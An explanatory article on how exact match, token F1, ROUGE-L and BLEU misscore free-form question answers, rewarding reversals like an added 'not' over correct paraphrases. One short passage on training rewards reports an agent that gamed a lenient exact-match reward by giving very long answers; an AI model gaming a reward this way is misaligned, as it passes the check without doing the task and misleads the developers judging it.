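# Why word-overlap scores misjudge free-form answers to questions and miss reversals of meaning

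## Reference answers and overlap scores

A question-answering system receives a question, usually with a text to read or search, and returns an answer. Researchers compare such systems by giving them the same questions and scoring the answers automatically. The most common scoring programs count how many words a system's answer shares with an answer supplied by a person. This method suits answers copied from the text much better than free-form answers. A correct answer in new words may share almost none of them with the person's answer, and a wrong answer may differ from it only by an added "not" or a missing "only".

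A test item consists of a passage, a question about it and a reference answer, which is the answer that a person wrote or marked. The system's own answer is the candidate answer, and the program scores it against the reference. Suppose the passage reads:

> The town library closed its reading room in March because the roof was leaking. Volunteers repaired it over the summer, and the room reopened in September.

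Suppose two readers of a passage are asked "Why did the library close its reading room?" One might mark the words "the roof was leaking", which is a span answer, copied word for word from the passage. The other might write "Rain was coming in overhead", which is an abstractive answer, stating what the passage says in the reader's own words. Both readers have understood the passage, but their answers would get very different word-overlap scores.

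### Exact match and token F1

The standard definitions come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia passages. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write the questions and highlight each answer in the passage, so every reference answer is a span of text from the passage. They said one benefit of this rule was that it made answers easier to score.

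Before comparing two answers, the program normalises both by removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and putting everything in lower case. (The SQuAD paper mentions only punctuation and articles, but later definitions, such as the one in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), include lower-casing.) Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the candidate is identical to a reference answer and 0 if it is not.

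Token F1 gives partial credit for the words, or tokens, that a candidate answer shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If the candidate has C words, the reference has R words and they share S, the formula reduces to 2S / (C + R). F1 ignores word order. SQuAD counts a repeated word as many times as both answers contain it, whereas some later papers, including *PiCA* (2026), write the formula with sets, so a repeated word counts once.

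With "the roof was leaking" as the only reference answer, which leaves three words after normalisation, four correct candidates score as follows:

| Candidate answer | Words after normalisation | Shared words | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roof was leaking. | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| because the roof was leaking | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| a leaking roof | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rain was coming in overhead | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

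The only word that earns the last candidate any credit is "was".

SQuAD reduces this problem by using extra references. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two further answers to each question in the development and test sets. Their program keeps a candidate's highest score against any reference, then averages these scores over all questions. If a second crowdworker had marked "because the roof was leaking", the second candidate in the table would score 1 on both measures. The fourth candidate's score would not improve, because annotators could only mark spans of the passage and so could not have supplied its wording.

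Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by scoring one annotator's answer to each question against the other annotators' answers. On the test set, the human score was 77.0% for exact match (EM) and 86.8% for F1. They attributed the shortfall mostly to phrases that one person included and another left out, not to real disagreement. Their example is "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. Scores also varied with the type of answer. On the development set, human F1 was 95.4% for names of people and 93.9% for dates, but 82.4% for verb phrases, where it is less obvious which words belong to the answer. Differences in wording therefore lower scores even when everyone copies from the same paragraph.

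### ROUGE-L and BLEU

Two other overlap scores came to question answering from neighbouring fields. Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin proposed ROUGE in 2004 for summaries.

ROUGE-L, the variant most common in question answering, partly accounts for word order. It replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form that uses this length to calculate precision, recall and F1 as before. "Leaking roof" and "roof was leaking" share two words, but their longest common subsequence is only one word long, so ROUGE-L is 0.40 while token F1 is 0.80.

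BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes it as combining precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, with a brevity penalty that lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. For example, the candidate "the old roof was leaking" has four two-word runs, and two of them ("roof was" and "was leaking") occur in the reference "the roof was leaking", so its two-word precision is one half. BLEU-1 uses only single words, while BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four.

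### From spans to free-form answers

A span test can include only questions that can be answered with a stretch of text from the passage. To allow a wider range of questions, later tests used reference answers that people wrote themselves.

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft dataset of about a million questions from Bing search logs. Editors wrote answers from retrieved web passages, and a second editor rewrote some of them, for instance if they copied too much of a passage or made no sense without the question. For the query "tablespoon in cup", the first answer was "16" and the rewritten one was "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Scored against each other, these answers have an EM of 0 and a token F1 of 0.29, although they give the same number.

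In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) objected that many MS MARCO answers were still verbatim copies, because nothing stopped the editors from copying. For their own test on books and film scripts, they showed annotators only plot summaries, asked them to answer in their own words and disabled copying on the web page. Even so, 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summaries. The answers average under five words, and a character's name can be written in only a few ways.

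*DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017) moved further from span answers. It contains 200,000 Chinese questions, and for most of them annotators wrote answers by summarising several documents. The average answer is about 70 words long. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Qasper, a set of 5,049 questions about research papers. Of its answers, 51.8% are extracted from the paper, 24.2% are abstractive, and the rest are yes, no or "unanswerable".

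The scoring changed far less than the answers did. MS MARCO adopted BLEU and ROUGE-L because, according to *S-Net* (2017), its answers need not be spans. NarrativeQA and DuReader used the same two scores, and NarrativeQA added a third, Meteor. Dasigi and colleagues applied SQuAD's F1 to every type of answer and called it an "automatic proxy" for correctness. To improve the scoring, Bajaj and colleagues tried a version of BLEU that draws on several editors' phrasings of the same answer. He and colleagues had noticed that "You can do it" scores as a close match for "You can't do it". They had systems label each answer to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no" or "depends", and compared it only with references that had the same label. They still used BLEU and ROUGE-L for those comparisons.

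People score much lower on these tests than on SQuAD. On NarrativeQA, one annotator's answers scored a ROUGE-L of 57.0 out of 100 when compared with another's. Kočiský and colleagues also ran a program that used the reference answer to find and copy the stretch of the summary with the most similar wording. It scored 59.9, at least as well as people who had read and understood the summary, though the comparison favours the program because it had two references to match and the human answers had one. On DuReader, the human ROUGE-L was 57.4. For MS MARCO, five of the best editors answered 1,427 questions, and Bajaj and colleagues kept whichever answer had the highest ROUGE-L. Even with that selection, the human score on the task that requires full sentences was 63.0.

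Differences in wording probably do not fully explain why human F1 on Qasper was 60.9. Dasigi and colleagues regard that score as a lower bound, partly because they scored people against fewer references than systems. But when they checked the annotators' answers to 100 questions by hand, they judged only 75.8% of them correct. Some of the gap between human F1 and a perfect score therefore comes from real mistakes, which an overlap score cannot distinguish from rewordings.

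### Why overlap scores remain in use

Researchers still use these measures. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tested a change to how language models process their input. One of their benchmarks was QuAC, a set of questions in dialogue form with span answers, and they reported token F1 and exact match as its standard evaluation. *QuAC* (2018) gives a human F1 of 80.8 on this set.

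Overlap scores persist for good reasons. They take only a few lines of code and need no annotators or calls to a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) scored 51,713 answers at every checkpoint of nine training runs. Each run had roughly 18 or more checkpoints, which makes more than eight million answers, far too many for human raters.

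The scores are also reproducible. With the same normalisation, the same pair of answers always gets the same score, so a result from 2026 can be compared with one from 2018. When a language model acts as judge, the score depends on which model is used. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports EM and token F1 alongside judge scores for how faithful answers are to their sources. Changing the judge shifted the absolute judge scores but did not change the ranking of the main systems.

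Overlap scores are also transparent, since anyone can recompute a disputed score by hand and find the word responsible. They are mostly adequate for short spans, too. Just over half of SQuAD's answers are dates, other numbers or names, which leave little room for rewording. But this last argument weakens as answers get longer and freer.

### Overlap scores as training rewards

The same qualities make overlap scores attractive for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. When the reward is EM or F1, a fixed formula computes it, so developers don't need a separately trained reward model. *TensorBLEU* (2025) traces the use of BLEU as a reward to 2015 work by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. Much of the recent work is on search agents, which are language models that write search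 queries, read the results and then give a short final answer. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes exact match as a representative reward for these agents, and *AutoSearch* (2026) also rewards each intermediate answer for any gain in F1 over the earlier ones.

Researchers have not settled which score makes the better reward. In preliminary runs for *ZeroSearch* (2025), an agent trained on "exact match" produced very long answers, which raised its chance of including the right one, and its developers switched to F1. SQuAD's exact match would give such answers 0, so the developers' program presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference.

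Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite order with a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged across seven benchmarks, the model trained on exact match (EM) scored higher than the one trained on F1, both on EM (0.422 to 0.391) and on F1 itself (0.496 to 0.471). The F1 run had collapsed because the model increasingly gave no answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a missing answer earns the same zero as a wrong one, but this is equally true under EM, so it does not explain why F1 training did worse. Small penalties for skipping the search or the answer fixed the problem and raised the F1-trained model's EM to 0.429.

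Jayadas and colleagues found the reverse with a much smaller model, of 0.8 billion parameters. Training on EM alone gave an average exact match of 0.271 after at most 180 steps, against 0.305 for F1 and 0.307 for F1 with a small minimum reward for well-formed answers. The EM reward came last in all three repetitions. They suggest this is because the model learns from differences in reward among five attempts at the same question. A weak model rarely matches the reference exactly, so all five attempts often score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, whereas F1 still separates a near miss from a complete miss. They did not record the spread of rewards, which would have tested this directly, and one EM run recovered late in training, so the EM reward may just take longer to work.

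On the questions that need several linked facts, 22.8% of the EM-trained model's attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on plain F1. In both studies, much of the weaker reward's harm came from unanswered questions, and neither study included human ratings of the answers. The answers were also very short, averaging under three tokens in the early training that Xu and colleagues measured. Word overlap is most reliable for answers this short, so the results provide little evidence about a model that learns to write whole sentences for the same reward.

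## How one word changes an overlap score

Longer answers can be reworded in more ways, and each word in them counts for less in the overlap score, including the one word that may decide what the answer means.

### Inserting, deleting or replacing one word

In this example, the reference answer has n words after normalisation, all different, and the candidate copies it with a single change. Token F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two answers.

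- If the candidate inserts a word that the reference lacks, all n reference words still match and the candidate has n + 1 words. F1 is 2n / (2n + 1).
- If it deletes a word, n − 1 words match and the candidate has n − 1 words. F1 is 2(n − 1) / (2n − 1).
- If it replaces a word with a new one, n − 1 words match and the candidate still has n words. F1 is (n − 1) / n.

| Change | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
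|---|---|---|---|
| One word inserted | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| One word deleted | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| One word replaced | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Replacing a word lowers F1 more than twice as much as inserting one. A replacement adds a word that the reference lacks, which lowers precision, and removes a word that the reference has, which also lowers recall. Because adding "not" is often an insertion and using a synonym is a replacement, a synonym can lower the score more than a reversal of meaning. In a ten-word answer, writing "physician" for "doctor" lowers F1 to 0.90, whereas changing "is safe" to "is not safe" lowers it only to 0.95.

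The two answers rank in the same order at every length, so any pass mark low enough to accept the synonym also accepts the reversal. *'Tis but Thy Name* (2022), a study of how to score answers that are names, likewise concludes that F1 does not track correctness well at any threshold.

A reversal also lowers the score less in longer answers. An inserted "not" lowers F1 by 0.09 in a five-word answer and by 0.02 in a twenty-word one. At 70 words, the average length of an answer in DuReader, F1 would be 0.993. A system that copied 70-word references and added one "not" to each could get every answer wrong and still average 99%.

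F1 penalizes a harmless word replacement as much as one that changes the meaning. *ENGRAM* (2025), which describes a memory system for chatbots, gives the example of the correct answer "Fiona was born in March" and the wrong answer "Fiona is born in February". Two of the five words differ, so F1 is 0.60. If only the month were wrong, F1 would be 0.80, the same score as for the correct answer "Fiona was born during March". Real systems make errors of this kind. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) found a system that answered "P is not equal to NP" where the reference was "NP is not equal to co-NP". These are different claims about classes of computing problems, but F1 ignores word order, so five of the six words match and the score is 0.83.

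Harmless extra words, by contrast, lower F1 most when the reference answer is short. An answer with all n reference words and k extra words has an F1 of 2n / (2n + k), which falls quickly as k grows if n is 1 or 2. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example where the reference is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50 if the article is removed. The same study gave one model three answering prompts on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9% depending on the prompt, and was highest for the prompt that asked for terse answers. The study attributes the whole difference to wordiness, but changing the prompt may also change which answers are right.

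Researchers still rank systems by token F1 on this benchmark. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) uses it as the primary measure to allow comparison with earlier results. It also reports that a model judge's scores for the same answers differed from the F1 scores by 27.5 points.

A reversal does not always lower the score less than a synonym does, because English often needs more than an added "not" to negate a verb. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests translation metrics with small, controlled errors. In one, "recommended" becomes "didn't recommend" in a sentence about a committee and a resignation. This removes one word and adds two, so F1 is 2(n − 1) / (2n + 1). The original sentence has 19 words after normalisation, which gives 0.92. Replacing "recommended" with "urged" would give 0.95, so the synonym scores higher here, though the reversal still scores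 above 0.9.

### Two worked examples

The problem is worse when a correct answer differs from the reference by more than one word. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives two opposite answers about wireless routers, "The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people" and the same sentence with "no impact" instead of "an impact". If the first is the reference, normalisation removes "the" and "an" from it, leaving eight words. The reversed answer keeps all eight and adds "no", so it scores 16/17, or 0.94. The correct answer "Yes, Wi-Fi affects human health" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

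The second example depends on the word "only". A parent asks, "May the drug be given to children at home?" The reference answer is "The drug may be given to children only in hospital", which has nine words after normalisation.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Words after normalisation | Shared words | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may be given to children in hospital. | No | 8 | 8 | 0.94 |
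| The drug may be given to children at home. | No | 8 | 6 | 0.71 |
| The drug may not be given to children at home. | Yes | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| No, only hospitals can give it to them. | Yes | 8 | 2 | 0.24 |
| No. | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first candidate gets the highest score even though it answers the question wrongly: without "only", it no longer rules out treatment at home. The second and third candidates are direct opposites, and the second, which is dangerous, scores higher. The word "not" makes the third candidate correct but lowers its score, because the reference expresses the same prohibition without that word.

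Exact match (EM) gives 0 to every answer in both examples, whether correct or wrong, so its zeros for the wrong answers are not an advantage over F1. It gives 0 when "only" is missing, which reverses the meaning, and would also give 0 for "kids" in place of "children", which is just a rewording.

### The same edits under ROUGE-L and BLEU

ROUGE-L accounts for word order, but this does not help with an inserted word, because the n reference words still occur in the candidate in their original order. The longest common subsequence is therefore n words long. Precision is n / (n + 1), recall is 1, and their harmonic mean is again 2n / (2n + 1). The formulas for a deletion and a replacement also stay the same.

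These scores weight precision and recall equally, as does *MemPrivacy* (2026), a study of memory for AI assistants. Yang and colleagues gave recall more weight by using a setting of 1.2 instead of 1, which reduces the penalty for added words and increases it for missing words. With that setting, the reversed router answer would rise from 0.94 to 0.95, while the drug answer without "only" would fall to 0.93.

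ROUGE-L takes word order into account, while token F1 does not. "The treatment helps adults but not children" and "The treatment helps children but not adults" contain the same words, so token F1 is 1.00. Their longest common subsequence is four of six words, not counting "the", so ROUGE-L is 0.67. But sensitivity to order can also lower the score of a correct paraphrase. "No, only hospitals can give it to them" shares "only" and "to" with the reference, but in the opposite order. ROUGE-L can count only one of them, which halves the score to 0.12.

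BLEU-4 reacts more strongly to a single edit because one word can interrupt several runs of words. The usual formula takes the precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, multiplies the four figures together and takes the fourth root. It then applies the brevity penalty, which is e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is below the reference's length r, and otherwise 1. For a ten-word reference with one change near the middle, the calculation is as follows:

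| | Word inserted | Word deleted | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 10 of 11 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word runs matched | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Three-word runs matched | 6 of 9 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Four-word runs matched | 4 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

An inserted "not" therefore lowers BLEU-4 to 0.70, a much larger drop than under F1. Replacing a word with a synonym lowers it further, to 0.66, so the correct answer still scores below the reversed one. In a twenty-word answer, the scores are 0.87 with the "not" and 0.86 with the synonym. The position of a change affects the score more than its meaning does. Replacing the last word of a ten-word answer breaks fewer matching runs than replacing a middle one, so BLEU-4 is 0.88. In a five-word answer, any change to the middle word leaves no matching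 four-word run, which makes BLEU-4 zero unless the program smooths the counts.

BLEU-1, which compares single words, can miss a deletion altogether. *H-Mem+* (2026), another study that uses LoCoMo, calculates it without a brevity penalty. Without the penalty, the drug answer missing "only" would score a perfect 1.00, because every word it contains is in the reference. The usual penalty would lower this to 0.88.

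Other researchers had noticed that word-overlap scores are insensitive to negation. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out that adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" leaves nearly all its single words and word pairs intact. Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, listed high scores for opposite meanings and low scores for paraphrases as separate weaknesses of BLEU and ROUGE. Yang and colleagues tried to fix both scores by adding a bonus for answers that take the correct side of a yes-or-no question.

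Data on real sentence pairs only partly match the arithmetic. In *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022) collected pairs that differ in one respect, such as a negation or a near-synonym, and compared metric scores with human ratings of how related the sentences are. They rescaled all scores, so only the order is comparable with the figures above. On the larger of their two sets, people rated near-synonym pairs 0.94 on average and negated pairs 0.60.

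The metric chrF++, which compares runs of characters as well as words, scored negations higher than near-synonyms, at 0.85 against 0.80. BLEU correctly scored near-synonyms higher, at 0.73 against 0.58. This may be partly because many real negations change several words, as "didn't recommend" does. If so, BLEU is penalising the amount of rewriting, and would still give a high score when the only change is an added "not".

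### Removing stop words

Some scoring programs discard stop words, very common words that supposedly add little meaning. Bulian and colleagues say it is common to remove them before calculating EM or F1. SQuAD's normalisation removes only the three articles, which rarely matters, but longer stop-word lists can remove the word that decides the answer.

Two widely used stop-word lists contain both "not" and "only". One comes with NLTK, a Python library for processing text. The tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* prints this list, which also includes "no" and "nor". The other is the 571-word list from SMART, a search system that Cornell University developed in the 1960s. According to *Chapter 3 Stop words*, part of an online textbook on text analysis, SMART's list contains all but ten of the words in Snowball's shorter list, and those ten are all contractions such as "she's". Snowball's list includes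 "no", "not" and "only", so SMART's must too.

*Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English lists and found that most, like these, contain "not". The ROUGE list in that collection is very similar to SMART's.

If a program applies the NLTK list to the drug example, the reference becomes "drug may given children hospital". The candidate without "only" becomes the same five words, so its F1 rises from 0.94 to 1.0 and its exact match score rises from 0 to 1. The two router answers also become identical. The correct answer "No, only hospitals can give it to them" shrinks to "hospitals give", which matches neither "hospital" nor "given", so its score falls from 0.24 to 0. The one-word answer "No" becomes empty.

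Whether a program removes the negation in a contraction depends on how it splits words and handles punctuation. Some programs split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", but Nothman and colleagues found "n't" in only one of the 52 lists, so these programs would usually discard the "not" in "does not" and keep the "n't" in "doesn't". A newer NLTK list, reproduced in Stack Abuse's *Removing Stop Words from Strings in Python*, includes "doesn't" as a whole word. But if the program has already stripped punctuation, the word has become "doesnt" and stays in the answer.

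Developers can avoid these problems by taking negations and words such as "only" off the stop-word list. This restores the penalty for a reversal, but the penalty is small. With the other stop words still removed, the drug answer without "only" and the reversed router answer both score 10/11, or 0.91.

### Weighting words by importance

Another option is to keep every word but give some more weight. One common method weights words by rarity, using the inverse document frequency, or idf. This is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero.

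A word's rarity is a poor guide to whether it can reverse an answer. When *Chapter 3 Stop words* ranks the words in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales from lowest to highest idf, "not" comes 19th, "no" 41st and "only" 45th. Weighting words by idf would therefore make an inserted "not" lower the score even less than it does under ordinary F1.

In *KPQA*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) tried to base the weights on the question instead. In one of their examples from MS MARCO, the question is how many steps a hypothesis test involves, and the reference answer is four. A system answered "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test." Seven of its nine words occur in the reference, so BLEU-1 is 0.78, but human raters gave the answer 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

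To find the important words, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on SQuAD and two other datasets. It takes a question and a sentence that contains the answer, and predicts which words form the answer span. Each word's predicted probability becomes its weight. Weighted BLEU-1 is the total weight of the candidate's matching words divided by the total weight of all its words. In the example, the two unmatched words, "there" and "seven", have about 94% of the weight, so the score falls to 0.06.

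The weights brought scores closer to human judgement. Lee and colleagues had people rate 1,000 system answers to MS MARCO questions and measured each metric's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is perfect. Weighting raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.68 for BLEU-1 and from 0.31 to 0.70 for ROUGE-L. Some of this gain came from training on other MS MARCO answers, but without that training the correlations were still 0.57 for BLEU-1 and 0.60 for ROUGE-L. The improvement was smaller on NarrativeQA (0.71 to 0.77 for ROUGE-L), probably because its short answers contain little besides key words.

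It is much less clear whether the method would catch a reversal. The classifier learned from answer spans, which are typically names, numbers and short phrases. Lee and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, one of their training sets, because those answers do not appear in the passage. The classifier therefore had few chances to learn that "no" or "not" can be the most important word. Their results by question type cover people, numbers, descriptions, places and other entities, with no separate category for yes-or-no questions.

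The weights would also have to be very uneven. For the reversed router answer, weighted BLEU-1 equals 1 minus the share of the weight on "no", so the score falls below one half only if the classifier gives that word more than half the total weight. A missing "only" is even harder to detect. Weighted BLEU-1 scores only the candidate's words, and in the drug example all of them match, so the score is 1 whatever the weights. Weighted ROUGE-L includes recall, but it counts matching words at their candidate weights. If the classifier shifts the weight of "only" onto the remaining words, the omission may lower the score very little.

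Free-form explanations pose a more general problem. Lee and colleagues examined 100 answers that one of their weighted metrics scored very differently from human raters. Of these, 31 were answers to description questions, and they traced 17 of those 31 disagreements to unsuitable weights. They suggest that such answers often have no clear key phrase, so a metric has to consider the whole answer. Other errors occurred on questions about numbers, where the classifier put too much weight on units such as "million" or "years".

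Weighting also doesn't help a correct answer worded entirely differently from the reference. "Yes, Wi-Fi affects human health" shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 under any weights.

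## When differently worded answers count as the same

Researchers need a separate standard for when two answers count as the same before they can call an overlap score wrong. Bulian and colleagues defined one, called answer equivalence, and paid people to apply it to thousands of answers from real systems.

### The definition of answer equivalence

A candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

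- It contains at least the same relevant information as the reference and leaves nothing relevant out.
- It adds no misleading information, and no excessive superfluous information.

Both small edits discussed above fail this test. Dropping "only" from the drug answer breaks the first condition, and adding "no" to the router answer breaks the second.

The relation is asymmetric, meaning that one answer may be able to replace another but not the other way round. A SQuAD passage attributes Warsaw's many plant species mainly to its location, and the reference answer is "location". A system answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions", which adds relevant detail and deserves full credit. If the longer answer were the reference, "location" would omit that detail and fail. Token F1 can't reflect this difference because it gives the same score in both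 directions, which is 0.17 here, or the 0.14 that Bulian and colleagues report if the articles stay in.

A candidate can also improve on the reference by leaving out irrelevant or misleading information. The definition therefore works only if the references are reasonably good. If a reference contained only misleading information, even an empty answer would satisfy both conditions.

Whether a detail is relevant depends on the question. For "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", the reference answer was "secondary school teachers" and a system answered "secondary school". The question already mentions teachers, so nothing is missing. For "What does the town lack?", the same two answers would mean different things.

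Occasionally, judging whether two answers match also requires a close reading of the passage. One question asks who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future. The reference is "women" and the candidate is "Queen Bees", which is right only because the passage uses that phrase as a metaphor for women. From a sample of 100 examples, Bulian and colleagues estimated that only 2–3% need this.

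### Asking people to apply it

The raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate. They then answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it give the person asking at least the same information, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
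4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

The rater stopped after answering "yes" to question 1 or question 2. A candidate counts as equivalent if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. The answers to the last two questions show why a candidate failed. In an early version, the researchers asked only whether one answer could be used in place of the other. This confused raters, so the researchers spelled out the conditions in the question itself. They also avoided the word "equivalent", which people might interpret in different ways.

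All the answers came from systems tested on SQuAD. Copies of a model called Albert produced some of them, each answering training questions it had not seen. BiDAF (2016), XLNet (2019) and Luke (2020) produced the rest by answering the development set. Bulian and colleagues left out every candidate answer identical to a reference answer and collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs of answers.

Raters judged 55% of these pairs equivalent, although exact match (EM) gives all of them 0. The share was 70% for Albert, 56% for XLNet, 54% for Luke and 32% for BiDAF, the oldest of the four, whose mismatches were more often real mistakes. Because the share varies so much between systems, researchers can't correct EM by adding back a fixed share of the answers it rejects.

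When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed in over 88% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.84, and researchers usually look for at least 0.8. However, only about 2,500 pairs had more than one rating, and almost all of them involved answers from XLNet. This level of agreement may not hold for a weaker system such as BiDAF.

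### Where F1 and the raters disagree

F1 can score an answer too high or too low. One system gave a rise in sea level as "0.5–1.4 m" and scored 0, although the reference, "50–140 cm", is the same quantity. Another system also scored 0 when it answered "He never graduated from the university" and the reference was "no".

Wrong answers can also score high. One question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather besides many sunny days. The reference answer is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" scores 0.67 although it suggests the opposite. The mistaken claim that "P is not equal to NP", mentioned earlier, scores even higher. Raters also rejected "June" as equivalent to "every June", though it scores 0.67.

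A right answer and a wrong one can get the same score. "Secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" and "O notation" for "Big O notation" both have an F1 of 0.80. Raters accept the first but reject the second, because "O notation" does not necessarily mean the same thing as "Big O notation".

Bulian and colleagues describe the overall pattern in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their introduction, they refer to "a similar ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers" when F1 is above zero, which sounds like an even split, or at least a constant ratio. But they write in their analysis that almost all answers with an F1 above zero were equivalent.

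Their accuracy figures allow a partial check. They split the ratings of the three development-set systems into two parts, with 46% and 45% of pairs equivalent. A program that accepts every pair with an F1 above 0.2 agrees with the raters on 85% of the first part and 82% of the second. Even if every error were a wrongly accepted pair, 75% and 72% of the accepted pairs would be equivalent. This rules out an even split above 0.2, but "almost all" may be too strong.

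A pass mark of 0.5 is also a poor choice. Raising the mark from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers agreement with the raters to about 76% in both parts, so most pairs that score between 0.2 and 0.5 must be equivalent. But a low pass mark does not make F1 reliable. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared F1 with human verdicts on the answers of eight models and found a correlation of only 0.45 even at 0.3, the most lenient mark it used.

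The high share of equivalent answers above 0.2 is probably due largely to SQuAD, where the systems copy their answers from the passage. An answer that shares words with the reference has therefore usually come from the right part of the passage, and the system can't insert a "not" that the passage lacks. Shared words are much weaker evidence of equivalence in free-form answers.

### Average scores and extra references

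Bulian and colleagues also used the ratings to calculate the share of all development-set questions that each system answered correctly, counting exact matches as correct. All figures in this table are percentages:

| System | EM | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

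EM is 7 to 12 points too low. F1 with all the references is only about 2 points too low, but it is less accurate than this suggests because its errors partly cancel out. "Rain" scores 0.67 and should score 0, while the long answer about Warsaw scores 0.17 and should score 1. Their average is 0.42, close to the correct average of 0.5.

F1 also depends on SQuAD's extra references. With only one reference per question, it drops by about 7.5 points for each system, to roughly 10 points below the human rating. Free-form answers can be correctly worded in more ways, yet tests that use them often have fewer references. Writing more references is expensive and brings diminishing returns, since the set of correct answers may be infinite.

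### Freer answers

In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) compared overlap scores with human ratings on three tests. The first was NarrativeQA, whose answers people wrote in their own words. The second came from SemEval-2018 Task 11, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers made it free-form by having a system write its own answers and using the correct option as the reference. The third was ROPES, a span test about causes and effects. Two of the researchers rated 1,300 answers, excluding exact matches, from 1 to 5 on how closely each captured the information in the reference.

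They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the answers in the same order as the raters do. For ROUGE-L it was 0.71 on NarrativeQA and 0.57 on the SemEval questions, whose references often share no words with the passage. For BLEU-1 it was 0.62 and 0.44. Meteor had the highest correlations, 0.75 and 0.64, perhaps because it also matches synonyms and words with the same stem. It still misjudged some easy cases. A NarrativeQA question asks who comes to pick up a package, and the passage says "two men (who are drug dealers)". The reference is "drug dealers", so the answer "two men" scores 0 on both Meteor and ROUGE-L, but raters gave it 5 out of 5.

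F1's correlation with the ratings was only 0.59 on ROPES, even though the answers are spans. Questions there usually offer two possible answers with similar wording, such as "tip A" and "tip B". If "tip B" is right, "tip A" scores 0.67. It would score 0.50 if normalisation didn't delete the "A" as if it were an article. F1 is therefore safe for span answers only if the likely wrong answers are worded differently from the right one.

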